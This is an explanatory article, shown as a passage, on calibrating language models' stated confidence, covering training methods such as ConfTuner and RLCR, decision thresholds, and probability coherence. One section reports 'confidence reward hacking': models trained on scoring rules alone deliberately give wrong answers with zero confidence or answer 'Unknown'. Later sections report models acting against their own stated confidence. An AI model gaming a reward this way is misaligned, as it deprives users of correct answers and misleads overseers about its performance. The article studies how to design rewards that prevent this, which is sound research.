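| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 76% | 67% |
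| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 96% | 80% |

Gemini's calibration error is almost as high as it would be if the model were certain of every answer. In late 2026, the most accurate entry on the leaderboard had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39%. The second most accurate had an accuracy of 46.5% and a calibration error of 20%, the lowest on the list.

Calibration errors on *Humanity's Last Exam* have fallen since the test came out, when they were typically above 80%. Much of that fall is automatic, because a model that gets more questions right has less room to be overconfident. But calibration also depends a lot on the particular model. In August 2025, Scale AI's results for the test already included a model with a calibration error of 34% at an accuracy of 20.3%, a lower error than that of most of the far more accurate models that followed.

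The test also exaggerates overconfidence. Its organisers only considered questions that several leading models had answered wrongly, or no better than chance if the question was multiple-choice. This favours questions on which models are overconfident, and newer models may well be overconfident on some of the same ones. Some of the answer keys are probably wrong as well. According to the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, an investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. On the much easier MMLU, Dai and Wang measured an ECE between 0.05 and 0.10 for GPT-5.2.

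### Supervised training with a scoring rule

To train a model by imitation to state its confidence, developers need a target confidence for every answer, but nobody knows the true probability that an answer is correct. Researchers have estimated it from average accuracy on similar questions, agreement among sampled answers, or another model's judgment. The trained model can be only as well calibrated as these estimates.

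Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid the problem by training on whether each answer was right. Their method works as follows:

1. The model answers a question and starts to state its confidence as a percentage.
2. At the point where the number comes next, the method reads the probability the model gives to each of the 101 tokens from 0 to 100. It rescales these probabilities so that they add up to 1.
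3. Training changes the model to lower the following loss, where qᵢ is the rescaled probability of stating i percent, and y is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if not:

loss = Σᵢ qᵢ × (y − i/100)²

This is the average Brier score the model would get if it sampled its stated confidence from those probabilities. Suppose the answer is wrong, and the model would state 99% with probability 0.5, 90% with probability 0.3 and 50% with probability 0.2. The loss is 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.78. If the model always stated 10% instead, the loss would fall to 0.01.

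The argument that makes the Brier score proper carries over. If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected loss is

p(1 − p) + Σᵢ qᵢ × (i/100 − p)²

The first term does not depend on the stated confidence. The second is smallest when all the probability is on the number closest to p, so a model that is right two thirds of the time should always state 67%.

Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, and tested them on it and on four other sets. The last two columns are averages over those four, calculated from the published results:

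| Model | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.69 → 0.74 | 0.23 → 0.13 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.69 → 0.72 | 0.31 → 0.25 | 0.60 → 0.68 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.52 → 0.79 | 0.38 → 0.21 | 0.52 → 0.65 |

The proof applies only to the model with the lowest possible loss, and training can stop far from that point. Qwen, for example, was still off by 0.42 on the same kind of question it had trained on.

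ConfTuner's training takes very little compute. It used 2,000 questions with one answer each and took four minutes on four graphics processors. SaySelf, an older method, sampled 100 answers to each of 90,000 questions, yet its expected calibration error (ECE) was higher than ConfTuner's on 14 of the 15 combinations of model and test.

The skill also carried over to other ways of expressing confidence. Li and colleagues asked the trained Llama model to say "high", "medium" or "low" instead of giving a percentage, and its average AUROC was 0.65, compared with 0.57 for the original model. They then asked it to express its uncertainty in its own words and had GPT-4o convert phrases such as "I'm fairly certain" into percentages. Its average ECE was 0.15, compared with 0.19 for the original model.

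A version of Llama trained to judge GPT-4o's answers gave better-calibrated confidence than GPT-4o itself stated, with an average ECE of 0.097 against 0.164. Kapoor and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues also found evidence that a model can judge answers written by another model.

### Rewarding accuracy and calibration together

ConfTuner leaves the model's question-answering ability to other training. Damani and colleagues wanted a single round of reinforcement learning to improve both the answers and the confidence. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model reasons about the question, answers it, writes an analysis of how uncertain the answer is, and then states a confidence c. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the confidence:

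reward = 1 − (1 − c)² if the answer is correct, −c² if it is wrong

Let p be the probability that the answer is correct. The expected reward is

p − [p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²] = p − (c − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (c − p)²

The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by stating c = p, which gives an expected reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the model should also choose the answer most likely to be correct. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and has a 60% chance of being right with "Canberra" and a 30% chance with "Sydney". The expected reward is 0.36 for "Canberra" with confidence 0.6, 0.09 for "Sydney" with confidence 0.3, and 0.20 for "Canberra" with confidence 1. If the reward depended only on correctness, "Canberra" would have an expected reward of 0.6 at any stated confidence, so the model would have no reason to state an accurate one.

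Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but for two thirds of the questions the researchers had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer it. They compared RLCR with a reward for correctness alone, and with that reward plus a separate judge, a second 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on graded answers. They also tested the models on six other sets of trivia, science, common-sense and mathematics questions.

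| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tests | ECE, other tests | AUROC, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward and separate judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

With the correctness reward, the ECE equaled the error rate on both HotpotQA and the other tests, and the AUROC on the other tests was 0.50, so the model was evidently assigning near-certainty to almost every answer. RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one percentage point and almost eliminated the calibration error there. On new kinds of question, the calibration error was still 0.21, which Damani and colleagues acknowledge is high.

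Results in mathematics were less clear-cut. After training on 15,000 problems, RLCR had an ECE of 0.10 on three mathematics tests, compared with 0.26 for the correctness reward, with nearly the same accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%). But the separate judge also reached 0.10, and it ranked the answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67 for RLCR. On five non-mathematical tests, RLCR had an ECE of 0.25, compared with 0.49 for the correctness reward, but was 1.6 percentage points less accurate.

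The researchers also tried first fine-tuning the model on 500 uncertainty analyses written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. This lowered the ECE on the non-mathematical tests to 0.18, but accuracy fell to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%. They suspect that this fine-tuning made the model lose some of its knowledge.

RLCR differs from ordinary training in both its reward and its written analysis of uncertainty, so Damani and colleagues tested the two separately. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its replies shrank from 249 tokens to 113. When they asked the model trained only for correctness to write the same kind of analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The reward therefore matters much more than the instruction to analyze uncertainty.

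### Confidence reward hacking

It might seem simpler to train on a proper scoring rule alone. If the model also chooses the answer, though, this goes badly wrong. Under the logarithmic rule, a wrong answer given with confidence 0 scores log 1 = 0, the highest possible score. An honest answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of

0.6 × log 0.6 + 0.4 × log 0.4 ≈ −0.67

A model can therefore score higher by giving an answer it is sure is wrong and stating zero confidence in it. The Brier score has the same flaw, since the honest answer has an expected score of −0.24 and the deliberately wrong one scores 0. This happens because proper scoring rules reward accurate forecasts, and the easiest way for a model to forecast accurately is to choose an answer it already knows is wrong.

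Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. A bonus for correct answers prevents it only if the bonus is large enough relative to the calibration penalty. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer, minus twice the squared error of the stated confidence. An answer with probability p of being correct then has a maximum expected reward of p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 earns 0, so it has a higher expected reward than the model's best attempt on any question the model is more likely than not to get wrong. If the logarithmic rule replaces the squared-error penalty and the bonus stays at 1, the same is true of every answer with a probability below about 0.65.

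Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards are safe. Let f(c) be the reward for a correct answer given with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. Their conditions amount to the following:

1. Stating the true probability gives the best expected reward. For smooth rewards, this requires p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p) = 0 for every p.
2. As confidence rises, the reward for a correct answer never falls and the reward for a wrong answer never rises.
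3. As confidence approaches 0, a correct answer is worth at least as much as a wrong one: f(0) ≥ g(0).

The third condition rules out hacking. A model that honestly reports probability p has an expected reward of V(p) = p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p). Differentiating V and applying the first condition gives V′(p) = f(p) − g(p). By the second condition, this difference never decreases as p rises, so if it is nonnegative at 0, it is nonnegative everywhere. An answer that is more likely to be correct therefore never has a lower expected reward.

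RLCR's reward meets the third condition exactly, because f(0) and g(0) are both 0. Doubling the squared penalty makes f(0) equal to −1, and the logarithmic rule makes it minus infinity. Damani and colleagues had proved that RLCR's reward is safe and that similar rewards work with any bounded scoring rule. The newer conditions are more general because they allow an unlimited penalty for confident wrong answers, as long as correct answers given with low confidence don't also receive one.

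Tan and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different rewards. These are some of its accuracies on two sets of mathematics problems and on HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed:

| Reward | Meets the conditions | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | Yes | 32.3% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Logarithmic rule alone | No | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
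| Brier score alone | No | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic rule | No | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | No | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus squared error (RLCR) | Yes | 31.2% | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Brier–logarithmic hybrid | Yes | 31.7% | 33.1% | 61.1% | 19.2% |

Training with scoring rules alone eliminated the model's accuracy. When the correctness bonus was too small, accuracy on HotpotQA fell most on hard questions, as the theory predicts. Doubling the squared penalty reduced the number of correct answers by 16% on easy questions and 54% on hard ones. The model sometimes replied "Unknown" with confidence 0 instead of attempting an answer. This is honest and less harmful than a false statement, but the user loses answers that would have been right.

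The conditions describe what a reward encourages, but they don't predict what training will produce. Doubling the squared penalty had little effect on hard BigMath problems, even though the model solved only about a third of them. The hybrid reward meets all the conditions, yet it lowered accuracy on easy DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%. Tan and colleagues don't establish exactly when hacking occurs.

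Tan and colleagues also connect safe rewards to a quiz proposed by Adam Kalai and colleagues. A correct answer scores 1, declining to answer scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t), so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above t. A program, rather than the model, can decide whether to answer: it draws t at random and submits the model's answer whenever the model's stated confidence is above t. Tan and colleagues prove that the expected score then meets their conditions for any continuous distribution of t. If t has density 2(1 − t), the expected score is exactly RLCR's reward.

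### Fixing the answer first

Rewarding Doubt uses the logarithmic rule with no correctness bonus. If the reward applied to the whole reply, the model could increase it by deliberately giving wrong answers and stating low confidence. Bani-Harouni and colleagues prevent this by splitting each training step in two. The model first writes its answer, which becomes a fixed part of the prompt. It then states a confidence from 0 to 10, and the reward affects only the tokens of that number, so training doesn't reinforce worse answers. ConfTuner has the same protection because its loss applies only to the confidence token.

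The researchers also keep the confidence used in the reward slightly away from 0 and 1 to avoid infinite penalties. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA and compared the result with a probe on the model's internal activations:

| Test | ECE, before | ECE, Rewarding Doubt | ECE, probe | AUROC, before | AUROC, Rewarding Doubt | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.346 | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.586 | 0.859 | 0.817 |
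| MedQA (medical exams) | 0.448 | 0.115 | 0.210 | 0.508 | 0.665 | 0.551 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.482 | 0.543 | 0.639 | 0.537 |

Accuracy on TriviaQA was 63.1% before and after training. The probe was slightly better calibrated on TriviaQA but transferred much worse. On CommonsenseQA, Rewarding Doubt did not improve calibration, though its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better than before.

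The method worked less well on Qwen models than on Llama. The ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.277 to 0.026 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.362 to 0.130 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 0.533 to 0.148 for Qwen2.5-3B. Qwen also gained less than Llama from ConfTuner, so the starting model seems to matter as much as the scoring rule.

Damani and colleagues object that training purely for calibration can harm accuracy, citing an earlier version of this work as an example. The stable accuracy suggests that the objection doesn't apply when the answers are fixed first. But training with fixed answers can't teach the model to answer better, so it suits a model whose answers are already good enough. RLCR is a better fit for a model that still has to learn the task.

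Rewarding Doubt is also slow, taking seven days to train on a single GPU. Its reinforcement learning samples and scores one stated confidence at a time. ConfTuner directly computes the average score over all 101 possible confidence values, which probably explains part of the difference in training time.

### Probabilities for several answers

Giving high confidence to answers that can't all be true is a sign that a model's stated confidence is unreliable. Damani and colleagues sampled several replies to each question, averaged the confidence given to each distinct answer, and added up the averages. If only one answer can be right, the sum should be at most 1. The RLCR model's sums were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often higher on other tests.

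Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees*, build this limit into the reply. Their prompt asks the model to spread its probability over all the possible answers, so that the numbers add up to 1. For open-ended questions the model lists the answers it considers plausible and gives the rest of the probability to "none of the above". Without any training, this lowered the ECE on most of their tests:

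| Test | GPT-4.1, one confidence | GPT-4.1, distribution | DeepSeek-V3, one confidence | DeepSeek-V3, distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 0.053 | 0.073 | 0.029 | 0.096 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.172 | 0.045 | 0.120 | 0.059 |
| MedXpertQA (hard medical questions) | 0.564 | 0.290 | 0.573 | 0.275 |
| HotpotQA without source paragraphs | 0.290 | 0.170 | 0.287 | 0.116 |
| Diagnosis from case reports | 0.263 | 0.030 | 0.283 | 0.071 |

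Having to assign probability to alternatives probably lowers a model's confidence in its first choice, which helps on hard questions, where models are most overconfident. On MedQA, which was easy for both models, the method made calibration worse. AUROC also improved in nearly all of these cases, rising from 0.715 to 0.812 for GPT-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, so the method did more than lower every confidence score. Longer instructions for thinking about uncertainty did not have the same effect, so the benefit seems to come from stating a distribution. The replies also use more tokens.

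Stating a distribution still gave better calibration than stating a single confidence after training with RLCR's reward. The researchers trained one version of Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA to state a single confidence and another to state a distribution. On HotpotQA, the ECE was 0.054 for the single confidence and 0.029 for the distribution. On the diagnosis questions, which were new to both versions, the ECE was 0.454 for the single confidence and 0.156 for the distribution. The two versions differed in accuracy by about one percentage point or less on each test.

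### Confidence for each claim in a long text

A long reply may contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, so a single confidence score for the whole text is not very useful. Bani-Harouni and colleagues took a step toward scoring claims separately by having a model give a confidence for each answer on QAMPARI, a set of questions that each have several correct answers. Training lowered the ECE from 0.532 to 0.082. A version trained only on single answers still reached 0.178.

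*LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) extends this to ordinary prose. It uses reinforcement learning to train models to add a confidence score after each statement as they write. On three sets of questions that call for long answers, these scores were better calibrated than confidence from repeated sampling, and the method was 20 times faster.

According to Tan and colleagues, LoVeC's reward applies the logarithmic scoring rule to the confidence given for each sentence, based on whether a judge finds the sentence factually correct. Long texts give the model more opportunities for reward hacking because it also chooses what to write about. A trivially true statement with confidence 1 gets the same perfect score as a certainly false one with confidence 0. If the reward consisted only of this score and also influenced what the model writes, it would favour safe statements over informative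 ones.

### Matching correctness or matching the model's own probabilities

ConfTuner, RLCR and Rewarding Doubt all train a model's stated confidence to match how often its answers are correct. *Direct Confidence Alignment* (Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues, 2025) instead trains stated confidence to match the model's log-probability confidence. It uses DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. This worked for some open models and was ineffective for others.

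Training on correctness and training on internal confidence can teach a model to state very different numbers. Suppose a model produces its answers to a certain kind of question with a probability of 0.95, as tends to happen after reinforcement learning, but only 60% of them are correct. Training on correctness should teach it to state 60%, while training on internal confidence should teach it to state 95%. The second model would report its own probabilities accurately but give the user too high an estimate of how often it is right. Some evidence suggests that ordinary verbal confidence already tracks a model's commitment to its answer more closely than the answer's correctness.

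The 60% figure is more useful for deciding whether to believe the answer, but the model's probabilities would still make it choose that answer 95% of the time if it got the same question again.

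## What calibration guarantees about decisions, and what it does not

If a model assigns its answer a 60% chance of being right, whether it should give that answer depends on how bad a mistake would be as well as on its confidence.

### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and abstaining earns 0. If the answer is right with probability p, giving it has an expected score of

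p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ

This is at least 0, the score for abstaining, when

p ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

To maximize its expected score, a model should therefore answer when its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), and otherwise abstain. The threshold rises quickly with the penalty:

| Penalty for a wrong answer (λ) | Lowest confidence at which answering pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 |
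| 10 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.99 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, guessing never lowers the score. Tan and colleagues analysed a quiz with the same rules, but it fixes a threshold t first and then sets the penalty at t/(1 − t).

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this game to measure action consistency, which is how often a model's choices match those the threshold recommends for its stated confidence. The paper also uses that confidence to calculate the expected loss from each choice that differs from the recommended one. The loss is (1 + λ) times the distance between the confidence and the threshold, so it is small when the two are close.

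By the same logic, if a ticket pays 1 dollar when an answer is right, a model with confidence p in that answer should buy the ticket at any price below p dollars. With confidence 0.6, it should buy at 50 cents and refuse at 70. If a user disputes an answer, the model should take account of any information in the user's objection and keep the answer if it is still more likely than any alternative.

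### A calibrated model can make every decision wrong

Suppose a model has an answer ready for each of 100 questions. It gives 50 answers a confidence of 0.9, and 45 of them are right. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 0.3, and 15 of them are right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0. The penalty λ is 4, so the threshold is 0.8. The model's score depends on which answers it gives:

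| What the model does | Score | Action consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only at confidence 0.9 | 45 − 4 × 5 = 25 | 100% |
| Always abstains | 0 | 50% |
| Answers everything | 60 − 4 × 40 = −100 | 50% |
| Answers only at confidence 0.3 | 15 − 4 × 35 = −125 | 0% |

Calibration is the same in all four cases because its definition relates confidence to correctness and does not include the decision to answer. So calibration does not imply action consistency, and improving calibration further could not make a model's decisions match its confidence.

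Measuring calibration only on the answers the model gives would not help, since each group of 50 is calibrated on its own. Perfect discrimination would not help either, because a model could have confidence 1 in all its right answers and 0 in all its wrong ones and still give only the wrong ones. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models make decisions like these.

### The guarantee for outside decision-makers

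Calibration does guarantee something to a person or program that makes the decision for the model. Take a group of n answers that all have confidence p. If the confidence is calibrated, np of them are right, and giving all of them earns

n × [(1 + λ)p − λ]

A rule that uses only the confidence can set the share of these answers to give, but it cannot favor the correct ones. The expected score is proportional to that share, so the best choice is to give all of them if the term in brackets is positive and none if it is negative. The threshold rule does this for every group, so no other rule that uses only the confidence has a higher expected score.

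In the example, such a rule can earn at most 25 points, while somebody who knew which answers were right would earn 60. If the model had given all 100 answers a confidence of 0.6, it would still have been calibrated, but the best policy would have been to abstain every time and score 0. How useful calibrated confidence is to a decision-maker therefore depends on its discrimination.

The original result, from the game theory paper *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (Foster and Vohra, 1997), concerns two players who play the same game repeatedly. Each player forecasts the other's next move and makes the best reply to that forecast. If the forecasts are calibrated, in the long run neither player could have done better by consistently replacing one move with another, such as playing heads every time they had played tails.

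The possible gain from such replacements is now called swap regret. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, state the general result that forecasts are calibrated if and only if people who trust them have no swap regret in any decision problem. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, credit this two-way version to Foster and Vohra's 1999 survey, *Regret in the On-Line Decision Problem*.

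Conversely, if answers with confidence 0.7 are right only 60% of the time, someone who trusts the confidence will buy a ticket for 65 cents that pays $1 if the answer is right, even though the ticket is worth only 60 cents.

These theorems assume that the decision-maker picks the best action for the forecast. Foster and Vohra list this as a separate condition from calibration. An outside program meets it because a programmer wrote the threshold into the code, but a language model can be calibrated without meeting it.

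The decision must also depend on the forecast alone. Foster and Vohra show why with a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose both players alternate between heads and tails in step. Each correctly forecasts that the other will play heads half the time, which makes either move a best reply. But the coins match in every round, so the same player always loses. The loser's moves depended on the round number, which the forecast did not take into account.

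A language model could go wrong in a similar way if it had 50 answers at confidence 0.9 and gave only 10 of them. Those 10 might include all 5 wrong answers, for a score of −15.

### When calibration is only approximate

Real confidence is never perfectly calibrated, but the guarantee weakens gradually. Suppose a group of answers has confidence c and accuracy a. The threshold rule makes the wrong choice for this group only if the threshold lies between c and a. The loss per question is then 1 + λ times the distance from a to the threshold, which is at most (1 + λ) × |a − c|. Averaged over all questions, the loss is therefore at most

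(1 + λ) × ECE

where the ECE has a separate group for each confidence value. With an ECE of 0.05, somebody who follows the threshold rule loses at most 0.25 points per question when λ is 4, but could lose up to about 5 points when λ is 100. Calibration that is good enough for low stakes may be much too poor for high ones.

Hu and Wu prove a similar result for every decision problem with payoffs between 0 and 1. Across these problems, the largest possible loss per decision from trusting miscalibrated forecasts is between ECE² and 2 × ECE.

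The loss from miscalibration can be zero in a particular problem. In one of Hu and Wu's examples, half the forecasts are 0.4 and come true 20% of the time, while the other half are 0.6 and come true 80% of the time. The ECE is 0.2. If the threshold is 0.5, the loss is zero because each forecast is on the same side of the threshold as the true frequency. But with λ = 2, the threshold is 0.67, so the rule rejects the answers at 0.6, which would have scored 0.4 points each on average.

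Estimating from data how much a decision-maker could lose is hard, as is checking calibration exactly, because few answers share the same confidence value. If every answer has a different value, a rule chosen in hindsight could use those values to accept every right answer and reject every wrong one. Compared with that rule, a decision-maker relying on even perfectly calibrated confidence seems to lose a lot, and Bairaktari and colleagues prove that a larger sample does not solve the problem.

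One solution is for the decision-maker to round the confidence to a coarse scale before applying the threshold. In the simplest version, the best number of steps grows with the cube root of the sample size, which suggests about 10 steps for 1,000 answers.

The threshold rule can help even when calibration is poor. When Wang and colleagues applied it to the stated confidence of ten models on *Humanity's Last Exam*, all ten scored better than they had with their own decisions.

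### Consistent decisions from bad confidence

A model can also act consistently with confidence that is badly wrong. Suppose it assigns a confidence of 0.95 to each of 100 answers, but only 60 are right. With λ = 4, a model with that confidence should answer every question. If it does, its action consistency is 100% and its score is −100.

The calibrated model that answered everything got the same score because it didn't use its confidence to decide when to answer. This model does use its confidence, but that confidence is poorly calibrated. Temperature scaling would correct it to about 0.6, but the model would still give all 100 answers.

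Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, draws the same distinction and gives an example from a chess variant. Players can secretly transfer royal status from one piece to another, and a player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece. Each turn, the model chose a move and stated how likely each of several enemy pieces was to be the royal one.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had given at least a 50% probability of being royal, and only one was. Capturing the royal piece wins the game, so these captures were sensible given the model's stated probabilities, but those probabilities were far too high. The test is hard because a piece that the opponent has left open to capture is less likely to be royal, but a well-calibrated player would have taken that into account.

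### Calibration on average and on the questions that matter

The guarantee for outside decision-makers holds only for the set of questions on which the confidence is calibrated. Suppose that, of the 50 answers at confidence 0.9, all 30 about history are right and 15 of the 20 about tax law are right. Together, the 50 answers are still calibrated, since 45 are right. But a user who asks only about tax law and follows the threshold rule will score 15 − 4 × 5 = −5.

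Difficulty can have the same effect as subject. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, found that models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tests, but substantially underconfident on easy ones. On a test that mixes easy and hard questions, these errors can partly cancel.

No imperfect model can be calibrated on every subset of its answers. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that on the subset of wrong answers, any confidence above 0 is too high. A user can't pick out that subset in advance, so this failure is unavoidable and not very informative. Calibration needs to hold on subsets that people can recognize beforehand, such as questions about one subject, and on the occasions when the model acts. Joshi's captures are such occasions,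 and good average calibration over all turns would not have made them safer.

### Different prompts can give different confidence

A model may not have the same confidence in a fact under every prompt. Matta and colleagues measured sampling confidence on 1,500 facts, each phrased in two ways, and found an average difference of 0.163 between the two phrasings. Much of this may be noise, because they drew only 16 answers per prompt. If the true confidence is 0.5 for both phrasings, chance alone produces an average difference of about 0.14.

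Changing the whole situation may matter more than rephrasing a question. Joshi found that tests on isolated chess positions overstated performance in full games by 28.4 points for one model setup and 41.2 for another. Confidence measured in a quiz may likewise be a poor guide to the confidence a model acts on during a task.

An apparent inconsistency between a model's stated confidence and its decisions is hard to interpret. Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.6 and then answers, although the threshold for answering is 0.8. It may be ignoring its stated confidence, or it may be acting on an internal estimate above 0.8. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such an estimate might fit a model's decisions better than its stated confidence does. Distinguishing these explanations requires formal tests of whether reported beliefs explain actions. An outside program that applies the threshold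 to the stated confidence avoids this problem, provided it obtains the confidence with the same prompt as the calibration test.

### Calibration and the rules of probability

Calibrated confidence is not necessarily coherent. Probabilities are coherent when they follow all the rules of probability across related statements. For example, the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1, and so must those of a complete list of mutually exclusive answers.

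Suppose a model judges 100 statements, half of them true. When asked whether each statement is true, it always gives a probability of 0.5. When asked whether each is false, it gives 0.9 for 50 statements, of which 45 are false, and 0.1 for the other 50, of which 5 are false. Its answers to both questions are perfectly calibrated, but the two probabilities for each statement add up to 1.4 or 0.6 instead of 1.

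A model that bet at these probabilities would be certain to lose money. For a statement in the first group, it would pay 50 cents for a ticket worth 1 dollar if the statement is true, and 90 cents for a ticket worth 1 dollar if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the model loses 40 cents either way. This combination of bets is called a Dutch book. The guarantee for calibrated confidence does not prevent it, because the guarantee covers only decisions based on one of the two numbers, and here the second number determines which bets the model is offered.

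Coherence does not imply calibration either, since consistent beliefs can be systematically wrong. But coherence is easier to check because, as *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes, the tests need only the model's own probabilities, whereas calibration tests also require the true outcomes.

Matta and colleagues built a benchmark that tests coherence alongside calibration and discrimination. In their main experiments, they sampled 16 replies from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model for each of 1,500 factual questions and added up the confidences of the different answers, much as Damani and colleagues had. The total differed from 1 by an average of 5.1 with verbal confidence and 4.1 with a version of P(True), because the model was nearly certain of several incompatible answers. Both kinds of confidence were also badly calibrated, which was unavoidable because at most one of those answers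 could be right.

Sampling confidence always adds up to 1 across the possible answers, so the researchers tested it on two-step questions, such as what the capital is of the country where a certain writer was born. They compared the model's confidence on the full question with its confidence on the second step alone, when given the correct country. The second step should be easier, but confidence on it was lower in 31% of cases. The researchers count all of these cases as violations of the rules of probability.

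That count is probably too high, because the 31% includes ordinary factual mistakes as well as incoherence. For example, a model might wrongly believe, with confidence 0.9, that the writer was born in France. It will then answer "Paris" with confidence 0.9. If it is told that the country is Australia, it may answer "Canberra" with confidence 0.66. These probabilities are coherent, although the first answer is wrong. Sampling confidence was also poorly calibrated in this experiment, with a root-mean-square error of 0.25, so the result does not show that a calibrated model was incoherent.

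*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) reports a cleaner test, in which the wording of the questions alone determines how the answers must relate. The test used 160 items, each with three labels of which exactly one applies, and asked separately whether each label was correct and whether it was not. It compared Jev, a commercial model trained by its developer for calibrated decisions, which returns probabilities instead of text, with Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model. The last column of the table gives the share of pairs in which a program with a threshold of 0.5 would accept both a statement and its negation, or reject both.

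| Source of the probability | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Both accepted or both rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 6.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, verbal | 0.122 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, probability of "yes" | 0.293 | 41.7% |

Jev was the most coherent on both measures, but its errors were about five times as large as random variation between repeated calls would explain. Its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average. Its probability for a label also differed by 0.09 on average between a yes/no question and a question that listed all three labels. Near a threshold, a difference of that size can change the decision.

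It is less clear whether better calibration brings better coherence. Matta and colleagues write that common ways of reducing calibration error leave coherence violations unchanged, but their detailed results are mixed. Asking Llama-3-8B to think step by step lowered its calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212 and brought its confidence on two-step questions closer to the product of its confidences on the steps. In a version of Llama-3.1-70B trained with human feedback, calibration improved slightly, but the match between two-step confidence and that product got 15% worse.

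Developers can also train for coherence directly. *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, another version of the same study, describes a method that penalizes a model whenever its probabilities allow a Dutch book. The method improved coherence more than fine-tuning on the Brier score did, including on kinds of questions not used in training.

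## Tests in which models act against their confidence

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models act on their confidence. It measured their confidence in one prompt, then observed the same models' behavior in another. The models had to bet on forecasts, decide whether to look up facts, and respond to users who disputed their answers.

The seven models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller open models Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small. All are well behind current models.

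### Betting on future events

The betting test used 366 yes/no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. All opened after the models' training data ended. Pal and colleagues measured each model's confidence that the event would happen, either as a stated number or as the probability of "T" when the prompt asked for T or F. In a separate prompt, they gave the model $100, told it the market's probability for each side, and required it to bet.

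The best bet depends on the goal. To maximize its expected money, a model should stake the whole $100 on whichever side it considers underpriced. The experiment's other goal was to maximize the expected logarithm of the money, which gives large losses more weight. *KellyBench* (2026) explains that pursuing this second goal also gives the fastest long-run growth for someone who bets repeatedly.

Let p be the model's probability for Yes, and m the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the answer is Yes. If the model stakes a fraction f of its money on Yes, each dollar it had becomes 1 − f + f/m dollars if it wins and 1 − f if it loses. The expected logarithm is

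p log(1 − f + f/m) + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

When p is above m, this is highest at the Kelly stake:

f = (p − m) / (1 − m)

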